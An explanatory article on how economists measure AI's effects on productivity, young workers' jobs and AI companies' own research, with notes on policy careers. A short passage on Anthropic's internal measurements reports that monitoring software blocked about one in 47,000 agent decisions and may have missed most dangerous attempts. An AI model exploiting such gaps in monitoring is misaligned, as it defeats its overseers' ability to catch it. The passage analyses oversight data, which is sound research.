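This model doesn't by itself predict job losses. Suppose AI takes over 30% of the work in an accounts office of ten people. Seven people could then handle the same workload. But the office's costs have fallen, so it can cut its prices and attract more customers. If it sells 43% more (10 / 7 ≈ 1.43), it still needs all ten people. It may also need staff for new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. Whether jobs disappear depends largely on how much more accounting work customers want at the lower prices, which no AI benchmark measures.

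### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, applied the model to the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The formula is

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

where each task counts in proportion to its share of the economy, and productivity means output from a given amount of labour and capital.

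Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and assumed that employers would find it worth using for 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, AI had cut labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%, and

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066.

Productivity therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

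The formula works well for small changes, but its inputs are open to dispute. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and it depends on what AI costs to run, which has fallen steeply since. If employers used AI for all of the 20%, the gain would be 2.9%. If the saving on each task were also twice as large, it would be 5.8%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same framework in *AI and Growth* (2024). The median result was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

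### When automation pays for more automation

Acemoglu's calculation takes AI's abilities as given. GATE, a model of the whole economy that Epoch AI released in 2025, makes them depend on investment. Companies invest in chips and research, which lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, part of which pays for more chips and research. Epoch AI found that this loop could lead to explosive growth, with more than a fifth of each year's output going back into AI, even when investors don't know how much work AI will eventually be able to do.

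In a textbook production function, adding machines raises output more when machines do a larger share of tasks. If machines do 40% of tasks, doubling the number of machines multiplies output by only 2^0.4, or 1.32, because the number of workers hasn't changed. If machines do 90% of tasks, doubling them multiplies output by 1.87. If they do every task, output doubles, and the economy can keep growing just by building more machines.

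The speed of growth then depends on how much the machines produce. In an imaginary economy, AI does all the work, a quarter of the chips wear out each year, and a fifth of output goes into new ones. If $1 of chips produces $2 of output a year, the stock of chips grows by 0.2 × 2 − 0.25, or 15% a year. If better algorithms raise that output to $4, growth rises to 55%. At $1.25, the economy doesn't grow. Explosive growth therefore needs both a lot of chips and research that keeps making them more productive.

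Bottlenecks are the main reason for doubt. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up and every product needs some of it, output can't grow more than tenfold, however fast the rest becomes. If that share is half, output can at most double. Economies can partly avoid bottlenecks by switching to products that need less of the slow work, but economists disagree about how easily they can switch.

| Assumption | Acemoglu | GATE |
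|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI does | 4.6% after ten years | A share that grows with investment |
| AI's abilities | Roughly those in early experiments | Improve with spending on chips and research |
| Extra investment | Adds a little to output | Drives the whole process |
| Main weakness | Inputs go out of date quickly | Needs calibrating with real data |

In the last entry for GATE, Epoch itself says the model needs more work before it can make realistic predictions, so an adviser should present its results as a scenario. Many other models can't help a minister choose between these two views. According to a survey by the bank BNP Paribas, many recent studies model AI as a positive shock to productivity, so the modeller has to decide the size of the shock first.

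### What exposure scores measure

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could perform or speed up. Researchers often use scores by Eloundou and colleagues, which rate each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. If six of an occupation's 20 tasks count fully and eight count half, its score is (6 + 4) / 20, or 50%.

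This doesn't mean half the jobs will disappear, because the score counts a task that AI speeds up the same as one it takes over. It also leaves out whether the employer would save money and whether customers would buy more.

*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI. Even occupations that earlier researchers had classed as replaceable grew. The effect was positive when firms used AI for computer security and negative when they used it for administrative work. Firms that adopt AI may have been doing well already, so this doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, but it is good evidence that occupations classed as replaceable don't have to lose jobs.

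### The American payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of AI and young workers, uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

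That figure is a gap between two groups, and it is much larger than the 1.9% fall in total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms. Employment at all ages rose by about 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the good news first in their summary of the August 2026 revision, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

The gap has grown more slowly than past headlines suggest. On the current measure, it has widened by four points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% now. Comparing the current figure with the 13% in an earlier version of the study would give six points, but that 13%, like the 16% in a later version, came from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm.

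Firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but they didn't dismiss more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, as classified from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable fall. This makes some other explanations less likely, such as an industry-wide slump, which would probably have affected older staff too.

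Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't estimated AI's causal effect. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Differences in education between occupations are a bigger problem. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points, and adjusting further for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

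This could mean that employers need fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI is best at exactly the work graduates do. In the second case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed. One rival explanation is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. Tucker (2026) tested this in *You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, using government records that match employees to employers. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out. Interest rates and other monetary policy could explain at most a quarter of the relative decline.

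Tucker's result makes it much less likely that the pattern is a quirk of ADP's customers. But Tucker also found that hiring fell immediately, and few firms were making serious use of language models in early 2023. Some employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or something else may have started the decline.

### The French and Canadian studies

In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues combined official records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. To score occupations' exposure to AI, they had a language model rate the tasks in the national employment service's list of occupations, taking account of the expertise, physical presence and human contact each task requires. The most exposed occupations include translators, journalists and people who carry out economic studies.

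According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. But young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed.

Suppose 100 young people used to join an exposed occupation each year and 100 used to leave. After these changes, 72 join and 77 leave, so the occupation loses five young people a year. Someone who looked only at hiring would estimate the loss at 28.

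Several French headlines made this mistake. According to the headline of *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (Rahmoune, 2026), AI had destroyed 75,000 permanent jobs a year. According to *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés* (Delacroix, 2026), AI was stealing 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates. Both headlines describe hires that were never made as lost jobs and attribute all of them to AI. The second also describes people in their twenties as graduates.

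The French researchers could check whether firms that reported intensive AI use had shrunk relative to others, which the ADP study couldn't do. The Banque de France reports no significant difference in total employment. This is evidence against large job losses so far, but it is weaker evidence about young people, because a firm can hire fewer juniors and more experienced staff without changing its total. Firms that use AI heavily may also have been growing faster to begin with, which could hide job losses.

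A large effect on total employment would be surprising at this stage. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains. Firms did expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

Canada's results are weaker still. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) grouped occupations by how exposed they were to AI and how well AI could complement the people in them. Employment generally grew in all these groups between November 2022 and December 2025. Growth was slower for young people and also for people without a degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*.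 The slower growth for people without a degree is hard to explain if AI is the main cause, since exposed jobs are more likely to need a degree. Mehdi and Frenette say they can't separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic recovery, rapid population change and the trade dispute with the United States.

A later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Royer and Tapp (2026) found in *The Weakest Link* that Canada's youth unemployment problem was worst among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in shops and restaurants, where language models can do little of the work. But the Bank of Canada found that people in occupations more exposed to AI had a higher risk of unemployment, mostly because they had more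 trouble finding work. It used exposure scores made for American occupations, so its result depends on Canadians with the same job titles doing similar tasks.

An economist advising a minister today could defend three statements. Hiring of young people in the United States and France has weakened more in occupations exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. AI is a plausible cause of some of this, but nobody knows how much. There is no sign yet of widespread job losses. A government that wanted better evidence could give AI tools to some of its offices by lottery and compare their hiring with that of the other offices, although this wouldn't show what happens when competing firms adopt AI.

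### How economists' advice reaches governments

Finance ministries have their own economists, who write for ministers and often publish the results. In France, the Treasury directorate (DG Trésor) does this work. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) explains that AI can replace workers or raise demand for them, and that studies can't yet determine the total effect because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. This is a fair reading of the evidence, though a minister may find it unsatisfying.

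Central banks need to know whether AI changes how they should set interest rates. A speech from the Banque de France cautiously described AI as one of several slow structural changes, like an ageing population, and as no reason for central banks to respond differently to the economy. Statistical offices mostly supply evidence, and their economists can use confidential records that outsiders may wait months to see.

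Academics advise governments through commissions and hearings. Aghion co-chaired the French government's AI commission, which reported in March 2024. At a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a speaker cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 17–30% of human work. The speaker added that the figures were forward-looking, open to dispute, and predated AI agents. These caveats are in the public record alongside the estimate, so anyone quoting it has less excuse for omitting them.

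The US Council of Economic Advisers works directly for the president. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's book about how Europe pulled ahead of China in the Industrial Revolution. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) reports that the Council argues AI could raise GDP a great deal in countries that embrace it, and that others may fall behind.

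The paper's main trend data include a 1.3% rise in US GDP from AI investment in the first half of 2025, which the Council compares with the building of the railways (AI News, 2026). Treating this figure as a sign of an AI revolution requires several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that a construction boom will lead to a productivity boom. GDP includes the cost of a data centre as soon as a company builds it, whether or not the centre ever does useful work. Economists therefore can't use the 1.3% figure to estimate either part of Acemoglu's formula, the share of tasks affected or the saving on each. In GATE, it would be evidence that companies are investing, but not that the investment pays off.

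The figure also depends on what counts as AI investment and on how the Council treated imports. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres, including $60 billion on imported servers, US GDP rises by only $40 billion. The French statistics office, Insee (2026), attributed a third of US growth in 2025 to business investment in digital services and infrastructure. With growth of around 2%, that would be about 0.7 percentage points. This is roughly half the Council's figure, even though Insee's category includes spending unrelated to AI. The two figures could be compatible, since they cover different periods and the Council's may be an annualised rate, but a user would need to check this before quoting either.

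The Council's last assumption, taken from economic history, is that countries which adopt a major technology early pull far ahead. That happened with steam power, but it took many decades, and other countries can rent AI over the internet, whereas they could not rent a British cotton mill. The Council admits that some AI investments will lose money and that the short run could be volatile, but it concentrates on long-term trends, so it gives little attention to a possible crash in AI investment. This is a serious omission for a finance ministry, which has to plan for the next few budgets.

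### Careers, and how they compare with compute analysis

Aghion's career shows how much academic standing can help an economist. He spent decades developing theories of growth through innovation and shared the Nobel prize for this work in 2025, the year after the AI commission reported. Few people can follow that path, but a commission also needs economists to do the calculations.

Bunel's career is a more realistic model. Bunel, who has been affiliated with Insee among other institutions, wrote the 2024 growth estimates with Aghion, worked on the 2025 study of French firms, and co-wrote the Banque de France's study of young workers with four others. In about two years, Bunel contributed to the French debate on both growth and jobs, mostly by applying standard methods to data that few outsiders can use.

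People also move from government into consultancies. Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe worked on AI assurance and adoption at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and represented the UK in an OECD working party on AI governance. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, then hired her to build up its work on the economics and governance of AI. The firm emphasised her policy experience when it announced the hire, which suggests that a consultancy with plenty of economists may have a greater need for people who know how AI policy works.

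| | Economist | Compute analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Usual credentials | Postgraduate economics, often a doctorate for research posts | No fixed degree; evidence of good estimates |
| Main tools | Regressions on workers and firms, growth models | Hardware calculations, databases, trend fitting |
| Typical data | Confidential payroll and employer records | Published papers, permits, satellite images |
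| Access to government | Permanent posts in many departments | Mostly consultations, expert pools and a few specialist units |

The two jobs overlap at Epoch AI. Before becoming independent in 2025, it advertised for an economist to develop what became GATE and to write two to four major reports a year. It asked for extensive experience in economic theory and research, and offered $110,000–150,000. Epoch's current researcher jobs pay about the same, and not all of them require research experience. So a doctorate in economics is a poor investment for someone whose only aim is a job like this.

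This route makes more sense for someone who wants to work inside a finance ministry or central bank, where the credential matters more and the posts are more secure. The main drawback is that it is slow. A doctorate usually takes about five years. Getting the data for a labour study can take months, and publishing the study can take months more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, mainly use exposure scores assigned by GPT-4, and several generations of models have come out since.

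Compute analysts can help economists with this problem. Acemoglu's 23%, for example, depends on how much AI costs to run, which trends researchers track every quarter. Recalculating the figure with current prices would be a good first project for a compute analyst who wants to work with economists, and finance ministries could use the result.

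## Measuring AI use from inside an AI company

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude usage records to identify the occupations where AI mostly automates tasks. Only Anthropic can see those records in full. Economists and other social scientists at the large AI companies can study such data directly, but their employers would gain from some results and lose from others.

### The teams

Anthropic's economics team, led by Peter McCrory, publishes research and funds outside research to help policymakers and the public prepare for AI's effects, according to Anthropic's *Economics*. The team's main publication is the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular report on what people do with Claude.

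The team also studies employers. One of its researchers, Nathan Wilmers, previously studied pay and workplaces at MIT. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers and two colleagues interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found that junior posts had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. These results are awkward for a company that sells AI to employers, which makes them easier to believe. But they also fit the company's public message, since Anthropic's chief executive has often warned about AI's effect on entry-level jobs.

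OpenAI hired Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University business professor who had worked in the Biden White House, as its first chief economist in 2024. At Microsoft, the research division has done much of the work on measuring AI use. In a 2025 paper also titled *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues classified 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They rated the user's goal separately from what the AI did, because a chatbot that explains how to fix a printer is doing a trainer's work while the user does a technician's.

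Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, co-wrote the Iscenko and Millet critique mentioned earlier, so one of the main arguments against blaming AI for the fall in young people's employment comes from Google employees. They may well be right, but an adviser who cites them should mention that they work for Google.

### The Anthropic Economic Index, step by step

The first step is to sample conversations. Anthropic (2026) based the Index's March edition on a single week in February. Since the June edition, Anthropic (2026) has sampled continuously, and the data show how misleading one week can be. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

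With samples this large, random error hardly matters. Coverage is a bigger problem, because the sample contains only Claude users. Some of the results also leave out Claude Code, the programming tool, so they miss a lot of technical work.

Software then removes identifying details, and Anthropic merges small groups so that nobody can recognise a person in the results. This protects users, but it also means outsiders can't check the labels against the transcripts, and rare uses disappear into larger categories.

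In the third step, Claude classifies the conversations by answering set questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether the user was working and whether Claude succeeded (Anthropic, 2026, January edition). Claude is therefore assessing its own work, and a new version might assess it differently.

Even a good classifier can badly misstate the share of conversations in a small category. Suppose 2% of conversations are about legal work. A classifier that recognises 90% of these, but also labels 5% of all other conversations as legal, would report a share of 6.7%. If legal use then doubled to 4%, the reported share would rise only to 8.4%, an increase of about a quarter.

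Next, Anthropic matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's list of what people do in each occupation, and then to the occupation that usually involves that task. The user may have a different job. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other tasks, which the Index counts under other occupations.

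Finally, Anthropic adds up the results and reports them mostly as shares. A task's share can fall even while people do more of it. If total use doubles while programming drops from 40% to 30% of it, people are doing 50% more programming with Claude than before.

### The June 2026 results

Explanations were the most common product of conversations in Claude's chat and office tools, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. About 35% of these conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

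The June edition also shows how much the product affects the results. When people wrote a blog post, the median conversation in the chat or office tools had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude's freedom to make decisions, which Anthropic rates on a five-point scale, was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. An economist who sees automation rising in these data should therefore check whether people have switched tools.

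Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' sessions. People who delegated the most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job prospects. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

These answers don't represent workers in general. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of employed Americans. AI enthusiasts may also delegate more. Adjusting for how long people had used Claude made little difference, but Anthropic acknowledges that this adjustment doesn't rule out the problem.

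### How OpenAI's studies differ

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method, with automated classifiers so that no researcher read users' messages. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only about 4% were about programming. Computing and mathematical tasks make up roughly 30% of Claude's use, so anyone who relied on one company's data would get a very different picture of AI use from someone who relied on the other's.

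The units differ too. OpenAI reported shares of messages, while the Index mostly reports shares of conversations. If people have 10 work conversations of 13 messages each and 30 personal ones of two messages each, work makes up 25% of conversations but 68% of messages. Comparing the two companies' figures therefore requires converting them to the same unit.

OpenAI has since studied Codex, its agent for programming and other long tasks. In a sample of individual users, 25.6% had given it at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Frequent users can be counted in that share even if they rarely assign such long tasks. If each request had a 1% chance of being that long, someone who made 100 requests would have a 63% chance of being counted.

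OpenAI also found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex. This gap between a person's job and their tasks also complicates Anthropic's Index.

### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

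Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded it on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

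The increase is striking, but it depends on where the graders set the threshold for "led". More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, so at least 64% was just below "led". A slightly more generous grader could have rated much of that work as "led". Human experts could test this by grading a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

The 26% figure also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and sped up nothing else, the research would take 74% as long, which is 1.35 times as fast.

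The oversight figures are harder to interpret. Monitoring software checked more than a billion decisions by agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That could mean the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or that the software missed most of their attempts. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Anthropic also warns that safety research needs less compute than training does, so the compute split understates the effort that goes into safety.

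OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference.

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and this affects the average success rate. With an even mix of those two kinds of task, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers learned from experience and made 80% of the tasks training-run checks, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI could correct for this by publishing the success rate for a fixed mix of tasks.

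Other figures measure only how much the agents ran. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. But reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week, so a lot of it probably went unread.

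### An outside check on Anthropic

The best test of these claims so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR studied staffing figures, compute figures, and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

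The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, inside access to unreleased models makes it much less plausible that capability jumped once and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest that reading.

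| Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude | 26% | How much faster the research went |
| Agent hours per employee hour at Anthropic | 6 | Whether anyone used the output |
| Agent-workdays per researcher workday at OpenAI | 3.1 | The same |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 46% | Success on tasks researchers keep for themselves |
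| METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress | About 2 times the earlier rate | The rate on open-ended work |

Before METR's study, the argument was mostly about staff surveys. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted Anthropic's figures for how much AI helped its staff and disagreed with the company about what such figures would imply. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood guessed that making the staff's work about five times faster would be enough.

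Anthropic and Redwood disagree about how much research depends on people's time and how much on compute. If experiments must wait for chips, faster staff don't help much. A fourfold productivity gain would be reassuring on Anthropic's assumption and alarming on Redwood's. METR (2026) had already objected in May that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence for either view because of its small sample and question framing.

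### Who decides what gets published

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's published study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

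The study also revealed that Anthropic described its research speedup differently in public and in private. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have conveyed the estimate better. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

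Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist and co-author of the ChatGPT study, left in September 2025 over what the company was willing to publish. Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (2025) reports that his farewell message described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Other people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects. A spokesperson said the economic research team did rigorous work and also studied where AI might cause disruption. Cunningham later joined METR.

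Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute because they can't see the studies OpenAI didn't publish. Suppose a company's economists complete ten studies, of which six are favourable to AI and four aren't. If the company publishes all six favourable studies and one of the others, 86% of the published studies are favourable, compared with 60% of all ten. The overall impression would be wrong even if every published paper were honest and careful.

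Staff may also worry about talking to outsiders. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them said the complaint concerned how they had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

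Someone offered a job on one of these teams should ask who approves publication, whether anyone has ever blocked a finished study, and what staff may tell outside evaluators. The answers matter more than the job title, because a researcher who can't publish unwelcome results can do little for public understanding, even with good data.

### Making company data easier to trust

Outsiders can check some claims without the company's help. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, using language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours of estimated work on 8% of the days they worked, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less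 or built it differently.

Researchers could check most usage data, though, only if the companies gave them access. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. This would be a big improvement if the evaluators could also publish what they found. A fair agreement would list in advance what the company may remove from the published findings and let a third party settle disputes. The evaluators could give the complete version to a government body. Mowshowitz goes further and backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

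Companies could also publish their methods, including the classification questions and exclusions, and set a release date before they see the results. People would then notice if a promised study never appeared. When a company changes its classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations, so that readers can tell a change in use from a change in labelling. If OpenAI shared its classifier, outsiders could run it on the ChatGPT histories that Epoch AI collected from 5,000 Americans and compare the labels with human judgements.

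If reporting is voluntary, each company can choose its own definitions or stop reporting. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A legislature could also require a few standard figures, such as the share of research that AI leads, and define them the same way for every company. But if stricter rules applied once that share passed 50%, a company at 48% would have a reason to understate AI's role when grading its tasks, so someone outside the company would have to do the grading.

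## Moving from trends research into policy posts

Some trends researchers would rather help make policy than supply figures to policymakers. It is hard to tell how often they succeed, because usually only those who got such posts have public biographies. Epoch AI's seven founders are a small group, but all their career paths are known, including those that led away from policy.

### Where Epoch AI's founders went

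| Founder | Later career |
|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Epoch AI's director |
| Anson Ho | Researcher at Epoch AI |
| Eduardo Infante-Roldán | Software engineer at Epoch AI |
| Pablo Villalobos | Epoch AI, then GovAI |
| Lennart Heim | GovAI, then RAND, then independent |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Founded Apollo Research |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Co-founded Mechanize |

The first three were still on Epoch AI's staff page in March 2026. Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation whose work includes evaluations and governance. Besiroglu left with three other employees to start Mechanize, which creates data for automating work and whose effect on AI risk is disputed. Epoch AI calls such departures natural and says it isn't trying to be a company incubator.

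Heim has done the most policy work of the seven. After GovAI, he worked at RAND, a large American policy research organisation, from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. He led its compute team and taught AI policy at its graduate school. By May 2026 he was working independently and advising governments and AI companies. Villalobos studied scaling and algorithmic progress at Epoch. According to GovAI's *Pablo Villalobos*, he now works on threat modelling, which means working out how AI could cause serious harm and how likely that is.

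None of the seven appears to have taken a permanent government job, but this is weak evidence about anyone else's chances. If a fifth of all trends researchers eventually took one, there would be a 21% chance that nobody in a group of seven had (0.8^7). Founders also have unusual reasons to stay with their organisation or start another. When these seven founded Epoch in 2022, neither the UK's AI Security Institute nor the EU AI Office existed, so there were far fewer suitable posts.

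### Trends researchers in government

There are few documented cases of trends researchers working in government. The clearest is Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET lists *AI and Compute* among his publications. In 2023 he was a director for emerging technology on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the US president. He then returned to CSET, where his project studies AI's financing, chips and algorithms, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026). But Lohn is also a cybersecurity specialist, so his knowledge of compute may not have got him the National Security Council post.

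Saif Khan has researched export controls and the supply chain for semiconductors, one of AI's main inputs, according to CSET's *Saif Khan*. His government posts, listed in *Saif Khan* from IFP, the think tank where he now works, closely matched this research. He covered semiconductors and AI at the National Security Council, advised a House committee on China, and was the commerce secretary's main adviser on AI policy.

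There are probably more cases, because government units rarely publish full staff lists and few junior analysts have public biographies. But two people from the same Washington research centre are too few to show that this is a well-used career path.

There is even less evidence of trends researchers joining companies' policy teams. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advises Epoch AI on partnerships, works on international policy at Anthropic, but he came from government. He spent two years as an adviser in Britain's technology department and helped create the AI Security Institute before leaving in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

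### Two advisers from other backgrounds

Jade Leung and Dean Ball reached more senior posts without being known for trends research. Leung led governance work at OpenAI until 2023, when she became chief technology officer of the new AI Security Institute. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, as Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. She split her time between the two jobs.

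Ball had worked mostly in management before he took a large pay cut to write about AI policy in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Roughly a year later, the White House's science and technology director asked him to lead the drafting of America's AI Action Plan, which came out in July 2025. He left government soon afterwards, after about four months there.

Leung's experience was in management, while Ball's was in writing. A trends researcher could more easily copy the early part of Ball's career, since anyone can start a newsletter. But very few newsletter writers get an offer from the White House, and jobs like these usually go to people senior officials already know or have read.

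### Routes into policy work

Most people can take smaller steps first. The table lists the usual routes in order of commitment.

| Route | Time needed | Pay | Citizenship and clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting on rules | A few days | None | Usually no limits |
| Expert pools | Part-time for several months | Varies; seldom advertised | Depends on the organiser |
| Contract work | A day to several months per project | Consultancy rates, paid to the institute | Stricter for sensitive projects |
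| Fellowships | Usually three months; some posts last a year | $18,000–24,000 for three months | Right to work in the country |
| Secondments | Months to a few years, part-time or full-time | Often the home employer's salary | Set by the host |
| Permanent posts | Open-ended | Government pay scales, often below company pay | Strictest for national security |

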